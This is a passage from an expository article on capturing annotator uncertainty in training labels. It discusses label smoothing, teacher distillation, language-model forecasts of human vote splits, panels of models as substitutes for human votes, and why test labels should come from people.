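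Hidden tests can detect avoidance directly. The designer takes a good reply, adds an error that a careful reader should notice, and pairs the altered reply with the original. Annotators who often call such pairs equal are either not reading closely or unable to spot the error, and either way their other ties are less trustworthy. The errors should vary in difficulty, since a test with only obvious errors would miss annotators who give up on subtle ones.

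It also helps if marking a tie takes as much effort as making a choice. When an annotator marks a tie, the designer can ask which reply she would pick if she had to. Clicking "equal" then saves no time, and the designer gets both a tie and a forced choice for the same pair. Over a few hundred pairs, the forced choices show how people break ties and whether they favour longer replies.

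## Using models to supply the uncertainty

Getting uncertainty estimates from a model costs far less than collecting them from people. The methods range from a fixed formula to language models that predict how people would vote, and they differ in how much information about each item they can use.

### Label smoothing and teacher models

Label smoothing spreads a share α of the probability evenly over all K classes, so the labelled class gets 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. In distillation, the designer trains a teacher model, usually on hard labels, and then trains a student model on the teacher's probabilities, often after softening them with a temperature T, as in temperature scaling. A photograph labelled "coyote" might get the following probabilities if the only other classes are wolf and truck.

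| Source of the label | Coyote | Wolf | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 97% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 83% | 14.3% | 2.7% |

Label smoothing uses only a photograph's hard label, so it can't show which photographs are doubtful. Every photograph labeled coyote gets the same probabilities, with truck as likely as wolf. It still reduces overconfidence. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that it cut expected calibration error from 0.150 to 0.024 on photographs in 100 classes, about as much as temperature scaling did (0.021).

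A teacher takes the photograph itself as input, so it can give wolf more weight on a wolf-like coyote than on an obvious one. However, as *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) points out, the teacher learned from single labels, so its uncertainty doesn't measure human uncertainty. The designer also chooses T, which sets how uncertain the labels are overall. Fitting T to a few hundred items with several human votes each would bring that overall level closer to people's, but it wouldn't change which photographs the teacher is uncertain about.

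Better teacher models may give student models less uncertainty to learn from. *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data* (2019) found that larger teachers made more confident predictions, and that training students on the teachers' probabilities worked only slightly better than training them on the teachers' top answers.

Combining label smoothing with distillation can make the student less accurate. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Müller and colleagues switched the teacher from dropout, another guard against overfitting, to label smoothing. The teacher's error rate fell from 0.67% to 0.59%, but the student's rose from 0.74% to 0.91%. They argue that smoothing erases differences between items of the same class, such as one coyote looking more like a wolf than another does. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) responds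 that smoothing preserves the relations between classes, but it also finds less variation within each class, which a soft label for a particular photograph has to capture.

Comparisons with human votes show the limits of teacher models more directly. Peterson and colleagues averaged the predictions of eight networks trained on hard labels. The average was closer to the CIFAR-10H votes than any single network's predictions, but not as close as the predictions of networks trained on the votes themselves.

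*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that eight image classifiers all agreed on 78% of the CIFAR-10H photographs where at least one person dissented. This figure overstates the mismatch, because each photograph had about 51 human voters and only eight models. If every voter had a 2% chance of dissenting on any photograph, 51 voters would be unanimous on 36% of photographs and eight voters on 85%. The actual figures were 36% for people and 84% for models.

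The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the spread of human votes is better evidence. It was only 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H, although stray clicks probably lowered it. It was 0.41 to 0.55 on a set of faces that up to ten people had sorted by emotion.

### A model's own doubt and its forecast of disagreement

A model's confidence in its own answer differs from its forecast of how people will vote. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item on which people split 60/40. A model that gives the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error on this item, but its confidence is off by 40 points as a forecast of the vote.

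Asking one model the same question repeatedly measures the instability of its output. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate each chatbot reply ten times. The most consistent models gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and others only 40% to 50%. Ten ratings from one model are therefore not equivalent to ratings from ten annotators, even if both sets are equally spread out.

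Ni and colleagues tested forecasts on hate speech, preferences between chatbot replies, and three kinds of emotion in online comments. The language models they used had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters and dated from around the start of 2025. They mainly measured the correlation between predicted and actual variance, where variance is p(1 − p) for a share p of positive votes. As a baseline, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model, on thousands of items with repeated human labels. The table shows the results for 1,000 randomly chosen items per task.

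| Task | DeBERTa trained on human votes | Best result from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Preferred chatbot reply | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Positive emotion | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Negative emotion | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The small model did better on four of the five tasks, even though the last column shows the best of many combinations of model and prompt. On chatbot replies its correlation was close to zero, so repeated labels don't guarantee a good forecast either.

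The team also tested 200 items per task on which the minority had between a third and half of the votes. The best language-model results missed the true share by 16 to 18 percentage points on average. Answering 50% every time would miss by at most 17 points, so the models showed little ability to tell one disputed item from another. However, nothing in their input indicated that every item was disputed.

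Asking a model for the expected share of positive votes worked better than asking it ten times for a label and counting the answers. The first method had the higher variance correlation in 95% of 120 comparisons. But the repeated prompt asked for the most likely human label. If 60% of annotators would label an item "yes", a perfect forecaster would answer "yes" all ten times, so counting the answers could not have recovered the split.

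Models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers were worse than conventional models at forecasting disputed items in most comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples and found that the reasoning models' forecasts were usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. Prompting conventional models to reason step by step improved their forecasts, so reasoning itself may not be the problem.

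Predictions of disagreement also tend to fail where annotators disagree most sharply. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, used models to predict the variance of offensive-language ratings from the text. The predictions correlated moderately with the actual variance, but the models often underestimated how opposed the opinions were.

### Predicting annotators the model already has data on

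Models predict annotators' answers better when they have examples of each annotator's earlier answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition, the 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, that tested this on four datasets. Teams predicted the distribution of answers to each item and, in a separate contest, each annotator's answer.

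For irony and inference, the score was the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. For sarcasm and paraphrase, where annotators used a rating scale, the score was based on how much probability would have to move, and how far, for the predicted distribution to match the actual one. Lower scores are better.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
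|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random predictions | 1.54 | 0.69 | 3.35 | 0.68 |
| Most common distribution in the training data | 1.17 | 0.52 | 3.23 | 0.60 |
| Opt-ICL (language model) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| twinhter (small BERT model) | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

The irony scores are easiest to interpret because there are only two classes. A distance of 0.42 means Opt-ICL, the overall winner, missed the share of annotators who found a reply ironic by 21 percentage points on average. A baseline that predicted the most common distribution for every reply missed by 26 points. Each reply had only about five annotators, so chance variation in the votes accounts for some of both errors.

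Opt-ICL put as many of an annotator's past answers as possible into the prompt, predicted each annotator's answer separately, and combined the predictions. Including past answers greatly improved its results, while including age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. The leading systems also used annotators' written explanations on the paraphrase and inference tasks, which probably contributed to the large gains there.

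Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore supports using a model to extend the work of a known group of annotators, but it doesn't show how well a model would predict new people's annotations.

A model can also use a few human labels to forecast how votes will split, without a record of each person's habits. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) gave Llama 3 and GPT-4o, both now old models, the labels that four annotators chose for inference items, along with explanations written by a model. The resulting forecasts matched the ChaosNLI votes about as well as forecasts that used the annotators' own explanations. The forecasts were poor when the model explained all three labels without knowing which ones people chose. Model-written explanations may therefore spare annotators from writing their own, but the forecasts still depended on the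 human labels.

### How many human votes a panel of models can replace

Newer language models match people's labels better than they match people's uncertainty. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 models, the newest from April 2026, with three human coders on 14 sets of 100 political texts. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, they scored 0.61 with one another, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them.

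The models also disagreed more on texts that divided the coders. The chance that two models drawn at random, with replacement, gave different labels was about 8% where the coders were unanimous and 25% where they split. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning sign. But a split of 11 models to two gives roughly 25%, so the models were usually much less divided than a two-to-one split among people. The coders were the paper's three authors. GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, helped to write the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow.

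*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on 2,000 online comments with 28 emotion labels. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two older open models labelled each comment 40 times. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers was 0.45 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for RoBERTa, a small model trained on human labels from the same collection. Some of the test comments may have been in RoBERTa's training data, which would make its divergence misleadingly low.

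Even where every annotator agreed, the language models' divergence was 0.31 to 0.56, which means much of the gap came from choosing different labels rather than failing to express doubt. All four models are small and were prompted to give their own answers rather than forecast the annotators', so stronger models with a better prompt might diverge less.

Adding more models helps only up to a point. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models each label ChaosNLI items and compared the share of models choosing each label with the share among about 100 people. They then calculated how many randomly chosen human votes would be equally accurate. The expected squared error of m human votes is J/m, where J is 1 minus the sum of the squared true shares, averaged over items. For a 60/30/10 split, J is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. A panel with squared error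 E is worth J/E human votes.

The panel was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 votes on the three sets of items. Li and colleagues estimate that unlimited models of the same kind would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. At the ChaosNLI annotators' speed, 2.3 to 3.8 votes take about 30 to 50 seconds of human work.

The formula also shows how to combine the panel with people. If annotators are drawn at random, chance variation in their votes is unrelated to the panel's error, so the best estimate weights the people by their number of votes and the panel by the number of human votes it is worth. Five human votes plus a panel worth 3.8 are as accurate, on average, as 8.8 human votes. If three of the five people and 90% of the panel choose "entailment", the combined estimate is (5 × 60% + 3.8 × 90%) / 8.8, or 73%. On a new task, the designer still needs many human votes on a sample of items to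 find out how many votes the panel is worth.

That value may also change with the prompt. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compared how much the share of tweets that people and models labelled offensive or hateful varied between versions of the same task. The standard deviation for offensive language was 3.3 percentage points for people and 4.6 for models, and for hate speech it was 2.7 and 5.1. Asking about offensive language and hate speech in the same form lowered the share that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7. The versions were not identical for people and models, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a designer shouldn't assume that a change to the form affects people and models in the same way.

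Images may be even harder for models. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 open models of up to 27 billion parameters on the same inference questions, with either a caption or the photograph it described. One of the best models matched the human majority on 91% of the caption questions and 55% of the photograph questions. The models' uncertainty tracked human uncertainty only weakly, whether they saw the caption or the photograph.

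### Why model-made labels need human test labels

If a model supplies both the training labels and the test labels, a student can get a perfect score by copying its mistakes. Suppose people split 60/40 on an item and the language model forecasts 90/10. A student that learns 90/10 has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of zero from the forecast, but of 0.31 from the human votes. A student that predicts 60/40 would match the human votes but score worse on this test. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that soft labels from a teacher can spread its biases in this way, and the generated digit labels in their study are an example.

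Testing a student with a different model from the one that labeled its training data doesn't solve the problem if the two models share mistakes, because the test model may give the student credit for those mistakes. Averaging the 32 judges in Li and colleagues' study left between 34% and 44% of the variance in a single judge's errors. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, about 3% would have remained.

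The test labels should come from people who haven't seen any model output. So should the labels used to choose T, set the weight of a panel or decide which language model to use. Otherwise the designer will favour whichever method best matches the model that made the labels.

### Letting people check a model's proposals

Models can also help direct human effort. In the procedure in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several models label each item, and experts then revise the instructions, concentrating on the items and classes where the labels vary most. Nakamura and colleagues recommend a similar process. When they clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, so part of the earlier disagreement came from the instructions and was not worth recording as doubt about the texts.

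This approach misses items that divide people but not models. Nakamura and colleagues correct for that by having people check a random sample. Suppose the models flag 10% of all texts as ambiguous. In the sample, they flag 9% and people judge 14% ambiguous, so the estimate for the whole collection is 10% + (14% − 9%) = 15%. If another 30% of the texts are clearly positive, the share of positive texts is between 30% and 45%. Reporting that range avoids forcing a label onto the ambiguous texts.

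A model can also propose specific alternatives for people to accept or reject, which is most useful when there are hundreds of classes. *SLaM* (2023) notes that even if a teacher's top answer is often wrong, the true label is much more likely to be among its top five or ten answers than to be an arbitrary class. At the pace of the digit study, marking five proposals "yes", "no" or "unsure" takes about six seconds, while marking all 200 bird species takes more than four minutes. The right class will most often be missing from the list on items where the model is weakest, so annotators need an easy way to add a class if the new labels are to correct the model's worst mistakes.

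Proposals may also influence the people who check them. In the anchoring experiments described earlier, people's estimates shifted towards a number they had just seen. Those experiments involved quantities, so they don't show how strongly a proposed class would affect an annotator.

A designer can reduce the influence of a model's proposals on annotators by asking for their own answer first, and by then showing the proposals in random order without probabilities. To measure the remaining influence, the designer should have a random half of the annotators work without proposals. Suppose 20% of this half name "wolf" as a possible answer, while 35% of the other half accept it when the model proposes it. The 15-point difference could mean that the proposal reminded annotators of a plausible class, or that they just went along with it.

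Items with known answers help show whether the model's proposals work as reminders, because reminders should add right answers more often than wrong ones. The designer can also occasionally propose an implausible class. If annotators accept "truck" for a photograph of a coyote, they are probably not checking the proposals, so their other acceptances reflect the model's output more than what is in the photograph.
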